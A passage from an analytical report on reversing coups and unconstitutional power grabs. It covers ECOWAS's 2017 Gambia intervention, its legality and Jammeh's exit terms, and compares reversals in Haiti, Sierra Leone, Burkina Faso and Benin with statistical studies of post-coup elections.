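ECOWAS leaders met in Abuja on 17 December. They asked President Muhammadu Buhari of Nigeria and John Mahama of Ghana to keep mediating, and said they would attend Barrow's inauguration on 19 January, the date set by the Gambian constitution. They also put troops on alert and authorised them to intervene if Jammeh did not step down. ECOWAS had more than a month to prepare, compared with one week in Niger.

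Buhari's last visit, on 13 January, ended without agreement. The same day, the African Union declared that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president from 19 January. Barrow, who feared for his life, left with the mediators on 14 January for a summit in Mali and then took refuge in Senegal. Jammeh declared a 90-day state of emergency, and on 18 January parliament tried to extend his term by three months.

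### 18 to 21 January 2017

On 18 January troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Togo began moving towards the border, and Nigerian forces helped to blockade the coast. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, in *Lessons from Gambia on Effective Regional Security Cooperation*, estimates the force at 7,000, under a Senegalese commander. Hartmann estimates the Gambian army at about 1,200, although Jammeh also seems to have hired some mercenaries. ECOWAS outnumbered the army by nearly six to one and had aircraft, ships and artillery.

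Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal, on the afternoon of 19 January. In his speech he told the armed forces to show their loyalty to him as commander-in-chief, according to BusinessLIVE's *Adama Barrow sworn into office in Senegal* (2017). Shortly afterwards, the UN Security Council voted to support ECOWAS. Some of the ECOWAS troops crossed the border that day, then halted while the presidents of Mauritania and Guinea and the UN envoy tried one last time to negotiate.

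Jammeh's support was collapsing by then. Ministers had resigned, and the head of his army pledged allegiance to Barrow. This loss of support mattered more than the number of troops on either side, because Jammeh could not fight ECOWAS without soldiers willing to obey him. On 21 January he agreed to leave and flew into exile, eventually settling in Equatorial Guinea. Barrow arrived in Banjul five days later.

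The Gambian army and the ECOWAS force never fought each other. The Global Observatory's *Gambian Gamble* (2017) slightly overstates the calm when it says that not a single shot was fired, since Hartmann reports sporadic fighting on 19 January between Senegalese troops and rebels from Casamance, the part of Senegal south of the Gambia. The crisis harmed people mainly by displacing them, and about 45,000 had left for Senegal, according to the UN refugee agency.

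### Whether the operation was legal

ECOWAS could appeal to its own treaties, to the Security Council and to an invitation from Barrow. None of the three is watertight.

Hartmann considers the treaty basis clear because the Gambia had ratified the 2001 ECOWAS protocol, which bans power "obtained or maintained" unconstitutionally. But the protocol specifies only mild penalties, such as suspension. The Africa Center finds the right to use force in Article 25 of an older ECOWAS agreement on conflict prevention, though the wording it quotes closely matches Article 45 of the 2001 protocol. In any case, the UN Charter overrides regional treaties, and its Article 53 forbids regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation.

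The Council did not give that authorisation. iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia’s new President Barrow* reports that an early draft of the resolution referred to "all necessary measures", the usual UN phrase for military force, but that diplomats removed the phrase shortly before the vote. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2337* (2017) expresses full support for ECOWAS's effort to have the election result respected "by political means first". It does not invoke Chapter VII of the Charter, under which the Council approves the use of force.

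All fifteen members voted for the resolution, but several said it did not authorise force. In the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Peace consolidation in West Africa* (2017), Uruguay insists that any authorisation must be express and given in advance, and that nothing in the resolution amounts to one. Bolivia said a mandate for force would need a separate resolution, and Egypt took the same view. The Africa Center is therefore wrong to write that the Council authorised the intervention. One can argue that the word "first" in the resolution implied another step might follow, which is presumably why these three governments spoke up.

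The remaining legal argument for the intervention is that Barrow invited it. A state may send troops into another country without the Council's permission if that country's lawful government consents. Barrow had won the election, Jammeh's term had expired, and the resolution endorsed the decisions of ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise Barrow as president. So although the Council did not authorise force, it greatly strengthened Barrow's claim to be the president who could consent to it.

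This argument has two difficulties. First, Barrow controlled no territory when he took office, and Senegal's ambassador described his appeal to the Council only as a request for help in ensuring respect for the people's will, without mentioning troops. Second, ECOWAS had been threatening to invade since 17 December and began its blockade on 18 January, when Barrow was still president-elect. His consent can cover the troops who entered after he took the oath and those who stayed on at his request, but it is harder to apply it to the month of threats that made Jammeh's position hopeless.

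Once Jammeh had gone, no government had much interest in arguing about whether the intervention was legal. A longer war with many casualties would probably have caused much more legal dispute.

### Hartmann's four factors in other crises

Hartmann attributes the outcome to four things: ECOWAS had a legal mandate, its members agreed that they could defeat the small Gambian army, Jammeh had no friendly governments to help him, and Nigeria and Senegal were credibly committed to intervening. The table shows whether the same conditions held in three other crises.

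| Condition | Gambia, 2016–17 | Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Burundi, 2015 | Niger, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Yes | Yes, under the same ECOWAS rules | Weaker; the dispute was over a third term | Yes, under the same ECOWAS rules |
| An army that outsiders could easily defeat | Yes | No; well trained and backed by militias | Doubtful; experienced in peacekeeping | No; two neighbours promised to join in |
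| No foreign friends | Yes | No; Angola and South Africa | No; some East African governments | No; Mali and Burkina Faso |
| Regional powers committed to fighting | Yes | No; Nigeria was reluctant and Ghana refused | No; the region was divided | Doubtful; Nigeria's Senate urged diplomacy |
| Result | Jammeh left | French and UN forces intervened, and the winner took office | The president stayed | The junta stayed |

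The legal mandate explains the difference least, because ECOWAS had much the same mandate in Côte d'Ivoire and Niger and did not invade either country. A mandate was clearly not enough to bring about an intervention, but it may have been necessary, since the Gambia's neighbours would have found it harder to assemble a coalition without one.

Côte d'Ivoire is the most useful comparison because its president, Laurent Gbagbo, also lost an election and refused to leave. ECOWAS recognised the winner, Alassane Ouattara, and threatened force. But Gbagbo's army had been through a decade of conflict, and Gbagbo warned that the several hundred thousand West African immigrants in the country would be the first victims of an invasion. He also had a better legal argument than Jammeh. The Gambian constitution lets only the electoral commission declare the result, whereas in Côte d'Ivoire a constitutional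 court full of Gbagbo's loyalists could overrule the commission.

Gbagbo held out for more than four months, until his opponents captured him in April 2011. Hartmann notes that French and UN forces, rather than ECOWAS, carried out most of the outside military action. Outsiders can therefore overcome a leader's refusal to leave even when three of the four conditions are missing, but they may have to fight. The outsiders who fought in this case were far stronger than ECOWAS.

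Burundi's neighbours did not intervene militarily after President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term in 2015 despite a limit of two. The East African Community, the regional bloc, could not agree on a response. Some members of the African Union supported sending a force, but the plan collapsed for lack of consensus. The Global Observatory points out that Burundi had influence in the Union and was a reliable supplier of peacekeepers. Its role in peacekeeping would make it hard to recruit a force against its government.

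Four cases can't show which of the last three conditions matters most, because all three were present in the Gambia and mostly absent elsewhere. The conditions also depend on each other. Nigeria could commit itself at little risk because the Gambian army was small and nobody was coming to help it. If Jammeh had commanded 30,000 men, or if a foreign power had stationed troops in Banjul, the same leaders might have chosen further mediation.

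Senegal is a partial exception, since it had its own reasons to want Jammeh gone. He had tacitly supported one faction of the Casamance rebels, and smugglers moved goods from the Gambia into Senegal's more protected market. Hartmann rejects the idea that ECOWAS was merely acting for Senegal, and Nigeria's involvement supports his view, because Nigeria had no obvious material interest in the Gambia. But Senegal's grievances probably made the threat of force more convincing, because Jammeh had less reason to suspect a bluff from a neighbour that would benefit from removing him.

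Hartmann also doubted that other African regions would copy the operation, because their leaders had less to gain from a rule that presidents who lose elections must leave office. At the start of 2017, ECOWAS heads of state, excluding Jammeh, had been in office for an average of 5.7 years, compared with 13.2 years in the East African Community and 19.5 in the Central African bloc. Most of the presidents who pressed Jammeh to leave had come to power by beating an incumbent's party.

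West Africa has since become less favourable to such interventions too. Mali sent soldiers to help remove Jammeh, but by 2023 its junta was offering to fight ECOWAS in defence of Niger's junta. President Alpha Condé of Guinea, one of the two presidents who persuaded Jammeh to leave, later reset his own term limit and was overthrown in a coup.

### What Jammeh was promised

ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations set out the terms of Jammeh's departure in a joint declaration dated 21 January 2017. The three organisations undertook to "work with" the Gambian government to:

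- ensure the dignity, security and rights of Jammeh, his family, his officials and his supporters;
- prevent any legislation inconsistent with those assurances;
- prevent the seizure of property "lawfully belonging" to them;
- leave Jammeh free to return whenever he chose.

They also promised to protect any country hosting Jammeh from pressure and sanctions, and ECOWAS agreed to halt its military operations. Jammeh would leave "temporarily".

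The declaration does not mention immunity or an amnesty. It guarantees Jammeh's rights as a citizen and former president under Gambian law, which would not normally stop a court from trying him for murder. Barrow's government, which runs Gambian prisons and courts, was not among the parties that issued the declaration.

Exile in Equatorial Guinea protected Jammeh far more than the declaration did. That country's government has not handed him over, and he left the Gambia with belongings that Hartmann values at $11.4 million, including a fleet of luxury cars. The African Union helped arrange his exile and promised in the declaration to protect a state that took him in, although its own 2007 charter bars ratifying states from sheltering people responsible for an unconstitutional change of government.

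### The dispute over accountability

Barrow's government set up a truth commission in 2017. It heard nearly 400 witnesses and in 2021 recommended prosecuting Jammeh and 69 others, according to Modern Ghana's *Gambia appoints special prosecutor for Jammeh*. *Gambia appoints special prosecutor for Jammeh-era crimes* reports the commission's finding that the state killed some 240 to 250 people during Jammeh's rule.

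In a 2025 speech sent out over WhatsApp, Jammeh announced that he would return to the Gambia that November and said a memorandum signed in 2017 guaranteed his return (The Standard, *The Gambia faces reckoning as exiled former president Jammeh vows November return*). The government replied that no such memorandum existed. It said the only document from the time was an unsigned declaration that gave him no immunity, and that he could expect to be arrested if he came back (The Point, *Gov’t: Jammeh free to return, but not free from prosecution*, 2025). He was still in Equatorial Guinea in the spring of 2026.

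The government has the better case on the wording. But a right to return home "at any time" is of little use to Jammeh if he would be arrested on arrival, and he may well have understood the offer differently in January 2017, when foreign troops were already inside the country. The mediators had good reason to leave the terms ambiguous.

ECOWAS has also moved from protecting Jammeh's dignity to helping prosecute him. In December 2024 it endorsed a special tribunal for crimes committed under his rule. Martin Hackett, a British barrister, took office as special prosecutor on 9 May 2026. The Institute for Security Studies' *The Gambia's first Special Prosecutor* questions whether a foreigner should lead a process that was meant to be Gambian. By September the government had given Hackett's office 5 million dalasi, less than it needs, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). That month the United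 States agreed to return $2.5 million of Jammeh's money, from property bought with stolen public funds, according to Transparency International's *US returns $2.5 million to The Gambia from confiscated assets*. The return does not breach the declaration, which protected only lawful property.

Victims have a strong claim to a trial, and the declaration did not waive it. But the next negotiation will be harder, because a president offered similar assurances can conclude from Jammeh's experience that only the host country's protection is reliable, and perhaps only while the host's government remains in power.

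### Which terms of the inequality moved

In the inequality from the first section, a leader stays if V − c(1 − a) − rL > E. In the Gambia, the chance of removal by force (r) and the value of leaving (E) changed the most.

Jammeh's prospects after leaving office worsened first. When he conceded on 2 December, he apparently expected to live quietly on his farm. After the interview of 7 December, he could expect a trial if he gave up office, and he withdrew the concession two days later. The dates fit this explanation well but do not prove it, and the corrected count may also have persuaded him that he could contest the result.

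Then r rose from a very low level in early December to near certainty once troops had crossed the border and the army chief had changed sides. The cost of sanctions, c, hardly mattered, because ECOWAS did not rely on an embargo like the one it later imposed on Niger. Jammeh had no patron, so a was about zero. The lack of a patron affected r more than it affected his finances, since no foreign soldiers were there to defend him.

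An example with invented numbers shows how the threat and the offer worked together. If V = 100, c = 10, a = 0 and L = 200, staying is worth 90 − 200r. At r = 0.05, staying is worth 80, and Jammeh stays unless leaving is worth more. If leaving means prison and E is 0, he leaves only when r exceeds 0.45. If exile raises E to 30, he leaves when r exceeds 0.3. The exit offer therefore lets a less certain threat succeed, though the threat is still needed.

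On 19 January, France told the Security Council that Jammeh was still refusing to leave, even though Barrow had guaranteed him the respect due to a former president. Offers alone had failed while Jammeh could hope that nobody would invade. It is less clear whether force alone would have been enough, because the final offer came when troops were already in the country. Gbagbo's long resistance suggests that some leaders will fight on even when they are losing.

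### How far the Gambian case generalises

The Gambia's geography makes it unusually easy to invade. It is a strip of land with a coast at one end and Senegal on every other side, and in 2017 it had fewer than 2 million people. Senegal could move troops to the border by road and supply them from its own territory. Few countries where soldiers have recently seized power are as small or as exposed.

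The political circumstances helped at least as much. Jammeh had lost an election whose result the electoral commission had published and he had publicly accepted. His soldiers did not occupy the commission's offices until 13 December, eleven days after it published the result. In Guinea-Bissau in 2025, the army stopped the count, so outsiders had no declared winner to support.

Barrow was also free to meet other presidents in Mali, move on to Senegal, take the oath of office in an embassy and ask for help as head of state. Mohamed Bazoum could do none of this because he was a prisoner from the first day of Niger's coup. Plotters who know the Gambian case have an obvious reason to detain the lawful leader first.

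The Gambian army also differed from a junta, whose top officers have a personal reason to stand by their leader because they carried out the coup themselves. Gambian officers had not overthrown anyone in 2016, so most of them could serve the next president without admitting to a crime, and their chief lost little by switching sides.

When a president refuses to leave after an election, outsiders also know in advance when his term ends. ECOWAS could plan its operation around the end of Jammeh's term in January. A coup normally comes without warning, and the best chance of reversing it passes within days, before most armies could organise. A force set up beforehand, with money and orders already agreed, would remove some of that disadvantage. The countries that contributed troops to the Gambia operation paid for them themselves, so it did not have to wait for a donor.

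The Gambian operation is therefore good evidence that a credible threat of force can remove an isolated leader who has lost an election in a small country, but weak evidence about whether such a threat would work against juntas in larger countries.

### A three-month mission in its tenth year

ECOWAS planned to keep its force in the Gambia for three months after Jammeh left, but the force was still there in September 2026. Vice President Muhammed Jallow told parliament that the mission had no fixed end date and that ECOWAS reviewed the need for it every year, according to The Point's *ECOMIG presence in Gambia remains open-ended, VP says*. The same week, allAfrica reported that Senegal was sending its tenth detachment, of 618 soldiers. One member of parliament compared the country's reliance on foreign troops to its reliance on foreign electricity, and Jallow denied that the Gambia had outsourced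 its security.

The long stay is plausibly justified, since Barrow inherited an army and security services that Jammeh had shaped for 22 years. But it means that the reversal required a much larger commitment than the few days in January did. It also leaves foreign soldiers protecting a president who has been in office for nearly a decade. Barrow once pledged to introduce a two-term limit, but bills to do so failed in parliament in 2020 and 2025, and he blames the opposition for blocking them. On 5 December 2026 he won a third term against Darboe, whose imprisonment had led to Barrow's candidacy in 2016. ABC News' *President Adama Barrow secures controversial third term in Gambia's election* (2026) gives his share of the vote as about 39%, almost exactly what Jammeh received when he lost.

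## Other reversals: Haiti, Sierra Leone, Burkina Faso and Benin

In Haiti, Sierra Leone, Burkina Faso and Benin, soldiers tried to seize power from a lawful leader who then kept or regained office, whereas in the Gambia outsiders removed a president who refused to leave. The fastest of the four reversals took less than a day and the slowest took three years.

### Haiti, 1991 to 1994

Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a Roman Catholic priest with a large following among the poor, won Haiti's presidency in December 1990 with about 67% of the vote. On 30 September 1991, less than eight months after he took office, the army overthrew him. Diplomats from the United States, France and Venezuela negotiated his safe passage into exile. General Raoul Cédras then ran the country through a series of civilian figureheads.

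Aristide was free to campaign abroad for his return. The OAS demanded his return within days of the coup and called for a trade embargo in early October, but the embargo leaked from the start. The European Community could not agree to join, and oil shipments from Europe kept Haiti supplied with fuel. In February 1992 the United States exempted some assembly plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti* (1995), many officers were reportedly making money from drugs and contraband and did not want to lose that income. A leaky embargo can raise V, the value of holding power, by making smuggling more profitable for the people who control the ports.

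The pressure increased in June 1993. The United States barred the coup's supporters from entry and froze their US assets, and the UN Security Council imposed a worldwide oil and arms embargo from 23 June. Ten days later, on Governors Island in New York, Cédras signed an agreement under which he would retire and Aristide would grant an amnesty for political crimes and return as president on 30 October. The agreement is the best evidence from Haiti that sanctions can push a junta to make concessions.

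The agreement put its ten steps in a bad order. The UN and the OAS were to suspend sanctions at step four, once parliament had confirmed a new prime minister, but Cédras did not have to retire until step eight. Foreign governments suspended the sanctions in late August. In September gunmen murdered a prominent supporter of Aristide. On 11 October an armed crowd at the harbour stopped the USS *Harlan County* from landing some 200 military trainers and engineers while Haitian soldiers stood by, and Washington withdrew the ship. Three days later gunmen killed Aristide's justice minister. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts believe the ship's withdrawal destroyed American credibility. ECOWAS also lifted sanctions too early in Mali in 2022.

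The UN restored its embargo in October 1993, but the secretary-general reported the following April that it had not been effective, according to UN Peacekeeping. In May 1994 the Security Council banned almost all trade except in food, medicine and cooking fuel. It also barred about 600 officers, civilian supporters and relatives from travelling. The junta responded by installing another figurehead president and, in July, expelling the international human rights monitors.

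On 31 July the Council authorised "all necessary means" to remove the junta, a phrase it later left out of its resolution on the Gambia. Cédras still had some reason to think the threat was a bluff, because both parties in the US Congress largely opposed an invasion. On 15 September President Bill Clinton told the generals to leave or be forced out, then sent former president Jimmy Carter, Senator Sam Nunn and General Colin Powell to negotiate. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 2,900 American paratroopers were already in the air during the final talks. On 18 September the generals agreed to resign when they learned that the planes were on their way.

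The agreement let the junta leaders take "early and honorable retirement" once parliament passed an amnesty, or by 15 October at the latest. It did not mention Aristide by name, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher complained that it was too favourable to Cédras. The vague wording mattered little once nearly 20,000 US troops had landed in a country with an army of 7,000. The United States provided the aircraft that took Cédras and his chief of staff to Panama, and released the junta leaders' frozen assets, reportedly worth millions of dollars. The asset freeze had not persuaded them to leave, but lifting it made the offer to leave more valuable.

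Aristide returned on 15 October 1994. Jakobsen's *Restoring Democracy in Haiti 1991–94* (1998) divides the crisis into a half-hearted round of diplomatic and economic pressure, a more effective economic round, and a final round that added a military threat. The order of events suggests that the threat mattered more than the sanctions. The generals conceded nothing during nearly four months of the almost total embargo, then gave way within hours of the planes taking off.

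The coup in Haiti killed at least 300 people according to the US State Department, and more than 1,500 according to Amnesty International. Estimates of the killings over the three years before Aristide's return usually start at about 3,000. In the same period, the US Coast Guard intercepted 66,954 Haitians at sea, and income per person fell by more than a quarter. *International Sanctions on Haiti* (Bohning 1999) reports that Elizabeth Gibbons, who headed the UN children's agency in Haiti at the time, later argued that the sanctions had even intensified the army's repression. When Aristide returned, only sixteen months of his five-year term remained.

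### Sierra Leone, 1997 to 1998

Sierra Leone was six years into a civil war when soldiers overthrew President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah on 25 May 1997. Kabbah, who had been elected the year before, fled to neighbouring Guinea. The soldiers freed Major Johnny Paul Koroma from prison, where he was awaiting trial over an earlier plot, and made him head of state. Koroma then invited the Revolutionary United Front, the rebels the army had been fighting, to join his government. Most of Kabbah's remaining armed support came from the Kamajors, a militia of traditional hunters.

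Nigeria had troops in Sierra Leone and tried to reverse the coup almost immediately. On 2 June its warships shelled the capital, Freetown, while its soldiers fought on land. The attack failed. Sierra Leonean soldiers and rebels surrounded a Nigerian unit at a hotel where foreign civilians were sheltering, and took some of the Nigerians prisoner.

ECOWAS imposed an embargo in August, and in October the UN Security Council also banned travel by the junta's members and the supply of oil and arms. On 23 October the junta signed a plan to hand power back to Kabbah the following April, in return for immunity for everyone who had taken part in the coup. It soon objected to disarming the army and demanded the release of the rebel leader Foday Sankoh, whom Nigeria was holding.

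In February 1998 a Nigerian-led force attacked again with more troops and captured Freetown in about a week. Kabbah returned on 10 March, nine and a half months after the coup. The Security Council had authorised ECOWAS to enforce the embargo but not to overthrow the junta, and it approved the operation only afterwards, as The Global Observatory notes. Nigeria's ruler, General Sani Abacha, had himself taken power in a coup in 1993 and, unlike President Tinubu during the Niger crisis, had no elected parliament to restrain him.

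The intervention reversed the coup, but the junta's soldiers and the rebels who had joined them after the coup retreated into the countryside and kept fighting. In October 1998, Kabbah's government executed 24 soldiers for their part in the coup. In January 1999 the rebels and former soldiers stormed Freetown and killed several thousand people before the Nigerian-led force drove them out. A peace agreement in July gave the rebels an amnesty and posts in government, but the war did not end until 2002, after the UN and Britain had sent troops.

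### Burkina Faso, September 2015

In September 2015, Burkina Faso's unelected president, Michel Kafando, was due to hand over to an elected successor within weeks. He was leading a civilian-headed transition after mass protests drove out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. The presidential guard, about 1,300 men who had protected Compaoré, stood to lose from the transition, and an official commission had just recommended disbanding it.

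On 16 September the guard burst into a cabinet meeting and detained Kafando and his prime minister. General Gilbert Diendéré, a longtime aide of Compaoré, declared himself head of state the next day. Crowds protested in several cities, and the guard fired on them in the capital, Ouagadougou. The AU suspended the country on 18 September and threatened the coup's leaders with travel bans and asset freezes.

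The presidents of Senegal and Benin, mediating for ECOWAS, proposed on 20 September to restore Kafando, give the plotters an amnesty, and let Compaoré's allies stand in the coming election. A new electoral law had excluded many of them. Protesters and civic groups saw the proposal as a reward for the coup. The next day, regular army units marched on Ouagadougou from garrisons around the country and told the guard to disarm. Diendéré had more elite troops than any single garrison, but he could not fight the rest of the army and the crowds together. The two sides agreed to avoid a battle, and Kafando resumed office on 23 September, a week after his arrest.

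The government disbanded the guard two days later, and the army shelled the guard's barracks on 29 September when some of the guardsmen refused to disarm. About 14 people, most of them protesters, died in the attempted coup. Diendéré never received an amnesty, and a military court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019.

Outsiders played a secondary role. By condemning the coup, the AU and ECOWAS made clear to wavering officers that a new junta would not be recognized, and regional presidents escorted Kafando back into office. But the mediators had been willing to concede far more than the army was, and if the garrisons had stayed in their barracks, the guard might have got much of what it wanted.

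### Benin, December 2025

On the morning of 7 December 2025, soldiers who had already failed to capture President Patrice Talon announced on Benin's state television that Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri had replaced him.

Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, who commands the Republican Guard, described the night in an interview that Benin Web TV summarised. At 2:10 a.m. two generals reported armed men at their homes, and he put his unit on full alert. Around 5 a.m. Tigri's men attacked the president's residence with armoured vehicles. The guard drove them off after 45 minutes, with one dead and one wounded on its side. The attackers went to the television station, broadcast their message, and fell back to the Togbin military base near the airport, where loyal troops surrounded them. The attackers also kidnapped the army chief of staff and the head of the National Guard, DW reported, but both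 later regained their freedom.

Talon's government asked Nigeria for air support because a ground assault on the Togbin base would have endangered nearby residents. Nigerian aircraft struck the base late that day. The government said the strikes disabled armoured vehicles and killed nobody, according to ThePrint. France supplied surveillance and logistics, and French special forces from Abidjan helped with what Tévoédjrè called mopping up after the Beninese army "had done the job" (eNCA's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup*). ECOWAS announced a deployment of its standby force from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone. Four days after the attempt, about 200 Nigerian and Ivorian soldiers were in Benin.

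Foreign force therefore probably did not decide the outcome. Foreign Minister Olushegun Adjadi Bakari told reporters that the coup "was already a failure" when Benin asked for help, according to The Standard's *200 W.African troops aiding Benin in post-coup 'clean-up'* (2025). Bakari and Tévoédjrè both had an interest in crediting their own army, and they disagree by two hours about when the attack on the residence began. But the order of events supports them, since the plotters had lost the fight for the president and retreated to a surrounded base before the first air strike. The strikes mainly shortened the siege and kept the plotters from reaching the airport. They also showed any still-undecided units which side would win.

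Nigeria had strong reasons to act. The Guardian Nigeria's *Why west African troops overturned Benin’s coup but watched others pass by* cites an ECOWAS source who said that regional leaders did not want to repeat their error in Niger. Jihadists had also recently claimed their first attack in Nigeria after apparently crossing from Benin, and another hostile junta on the border would have made them harder to fight. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* adds that Tinubu could recover some of the standing lost in 2023, although critics at home accused him of serving French interests.

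Benin has since arrested about 80 people, but Tigri is still at large, according to *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État* (A. S., 2026). In July 2026 the military authorities republished their list of wanted suspects and offered a reward (Tognon, 2026, *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit*).

### The reversals compared

| Case | Time to reversal | Lawful leader | Army at home | Balance of force | Exit offer |
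|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1991–94 | Three years | Free, in exile | Backed the coup | About 20,000 US troops against 7,000 | Amnesty, exile and release of frozen assets; accepted |
| Sierra Leone, 1997–98 | Nine and a half months | Free, in Guinea | Mostly backed the coup; a militia stayed loyal | Nigerian-led force too weak in June 1997, strong enough in February 1998 | Immunity; signed but not carried out |
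| Burkina Faso, 2015 | One week | Detained | Mostly opposed the coup | Regular army against a guard of about 1,300 | Amnesty proposed, then dropped |
| Gambia, 2016–17 | Six weeks | Free, in Senegal | Chief changed sides at the end | 7,000 ECOWAS troops against about 1,200 | Exile and written assurances; accepted |
| Benin, 2025 | Less than a day | Free, in the country | Mostly loyal | Loyal army and Nigerian aircraft against a small group | None made public |

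In all four cases, the side defending the lawful leader eventually had the stronger force and was visibly willing to use it. How long the reversal took and how many people died depended greatly on where that force came from. In Burkina Faso and Benin, it was mainly the country's own army, and the crisis ended within a week with few deaths. In Haiti and Sierra Leone, the army had sided with the coup, so outsiders had to send their own troops, and they took months or years to agree on the intervention and prepare it.

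In the two long cases, embargoes obtained agreements to hand back power but were not enough to enforce them. Haiti's junta signed in July 1993 and Sierra Leone's in October 1997, but neither complied until foreign troops arrived or were about to. A junta risks little by signing an agreement it can break later, and in Haiti signing even brought a suspension of the sanctions.

Exit offers made a difference only when the danger to the plotters fell within a fairly narrow range. Sierra Leone's junta was promised immunity but faced no imminent attack, so it stayed. Cédras and Jammeh accepted similar offers once an invasion was under way. In Burkina Faso, the plotters' position collapsed so quickly that the government no longer needed to offer them anything. The inequality from the first section predicts this pattern.

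Four of the five leaders were free, and each helped foreign governments act. Aristide negotiated and signed for Haiti's lawful government, Kabbah kept a recognised government running in Guinea, Barrow took the oath in an embassy, and Talon asked for aircraft. Kafando was captive and could do nothing comparable, but the officers who marched on Ouagadougou did not need his request to act. Capturing the leader seems to protect a coup more from foreign intervention than from a split in the army.

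### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

All five cases are in the table because the coup was undone, so the outsiders' perfect success rate among them is meaningless. Even the features these cases share prove little unless the cases where outsiders failed lacked them.

Some failures had the same features as the reversals. Manuel Zelaya of Honduras was free, had the whole region's support and faced a junta without a patron, yet never returned to office. In Guinea-Bissau, Nigeria sheltered the presumed winner of the election, Fernando Dias, in its embassy. Dersso (2025) reports in *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS’s response* that ECOWAS first demanded that the electoral commission publish the results, then settled in mid-December for a short transition and a new vote. It had sent troops to Benin a week earlier. Dersso argues that ECOWAS could at least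 have recognised the winner or used the regional monetary union to pressure the junta, as it had done in Côte d'Ivoire.

The successes and these failures differ more clearly in whether the coup leaders faced superior force. Nobody offered to fight for Zelaya or Dias, and ECOWAS threatened Niger with an army it had not assembled. But these cases are hand-picked, and there are exceptions. In São Tomé and Príncipe in 2003, soldiers gave power back after a week in return for an amnesty, without a foreign invasion.

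Calculating a success rate would require a list of every coup that outsiders tried to reverse, including those where they gave up after a few days of diplomacy. The recent African record suggests that the rate would be low. *ECOWAS takes action sends message to thwart Benin coup* (2026), an article in the US military's Africa Command publication ADF Magazine, counts eleven successful African coups since 2020, none of which was lastingly reversed. The article nevertheless presents Benin as proof that ECOWAS can preserve peace in West Africa.

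### Whether the first hours decide

Diplomats often speak of a "golden hour" after a coup, when outsiders can still reverse it. The phrase comes from emergency medicine, where doctors try to get a badly injured patient to hospital within sixty minutes. Todd Moss, a former US official, made it the title of a 2014 thriller, in which a professor discovers that the chance of reversing a coup drops sharply after 100 hours.

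Moss (2023), in *What about the Golden Hour?*, calls the statistical part of the idea "pure imagination" and admits to having no data that would prove it. The idea rests on experience and a plausible mechanism. In August 2008, Moss flew to Mauritania a few days after a general had arrested the elected president, tried to reverse the coup and failed. Moss argues that everyone in the country is watching to see who will win, and that once they have decided, a new balance sets in that is hard to disturb.

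Most reversals happen early, as Powell told VOA, but that alone does not show that outsiders gain by acting quickly, because badly planned coups would collapse early anyway. Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical coups, 40 are weak, with a 50% chance of collapsing on any given day, and 60 are strong, with a 1% chance. About 21 collapse on the first day. After a week almost all the weak ones have gone, and only about 1.3% of the remaining coups collapse on the eighth day. The daily chance of reversal has fallen by more than 90%, although no individual coup has become harder to reverse.

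The case histories give better support for acting early, with some qualifications. An analyst quoted by DW said Nigeria had little time in which it could help stop the attempt in Benin, and a delay might have given Tigri time to win over other units. But the Republican Guard had already kept the attackers away from Talon during the most important 45 minutes, before any foreign government was involved. In Niger, Bazoum was already a prisoner, so even a response within hours would have meant a hostage rescue. The first hours probably matter most because they determine whether the plotters hold the leader and the army's commanders. Outsiders can influence that mainly by preparing beforehand, such as by training a guard or agreeing on how the government would ask for help.

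A coup can still be reversed late. Haiti's was reversed after three years, but thousands of people died in the meantime. By then the easier ways of reversing it were gone, and it took an invasion force.

### The cost of a failed rescue

Intervening quickly can also backfire. Nigeria attacked Freetown only eight days after the coup in Sierra Leone, and its defeat left the junta stronger. Koroma's men had beaten the region's largest army and captured some of its soldiers, so they had less reason to believe the next threat. The next serious attack came eight months later. The retreat of the *Harlan County* did similar damage in Haiti, though no one fired on the ship. A failed rescue may also kill a president whom the plotters are holding.

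The Council on Foreign Relations adds that outsiders may intervene in a coup that would have failed on its own. They should therefore be more confident of success before they act. Suppose a successful rescue is worth 1 and a failed one minus 2, compared with leaving the coup in place. If the coup would otherwise certainly survive, a rescue is worth trying when its chance of success is above two thirds. If the coup has an even chance of collapsing without intervention, doing nothing is worth 0.5, and the threshold rises to about 83%.

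Benin's request probably met even that higher threshold. The plotters were surrounded and did not have the president, and air strikes put few Nigerian soldiers at risk. Tinubu's decision was sound, but it is weak evidence that Nigeria would attack a junta that held both the president and the capital.

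## What statistical studies find about outside reactions

Political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of coups and looked for patterns in them, because hand-picked cases can't show how often outside pressure works. Few of their studies measure whether the ousted leader came back. Most measure whether the new rulers held elections, how long they stayed in power, how democratic the country later became, or whether fewer officers attempted coups in the first place.

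### Elections after coups

Marinov and Goemans (2013) found in *Coups and Democracy* that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure because the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups.

*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), an earlier draft of the article, describes the method behind this result. Goemans and Marinov used a database of political leaders in 164 countries to examine how each leader left office, and identified 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. They then measured how long each country took to hold a competitive election, meaning one in which opponents could run, several parties could take part and the leader's own office was at stake. If a country had another coup before holding one, they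 restarted the measurement from the later coup. Counting only the last coup in any year left 210 cases.

| | Coups of 1960–1990 | Coups of 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 167 | 43 |
| Competitive election within five years | 25% | 74% |
| Share of elections that replaced the incumbent | 62% | 51% |
| Share of elections after which the coup leader was out of power | 78% | 76% |

Elections became three times as common after coups, though they were slightly less likely to replace the incumbent. International observers judged 82% of the elections they monitored after 1990 to be free and fair.

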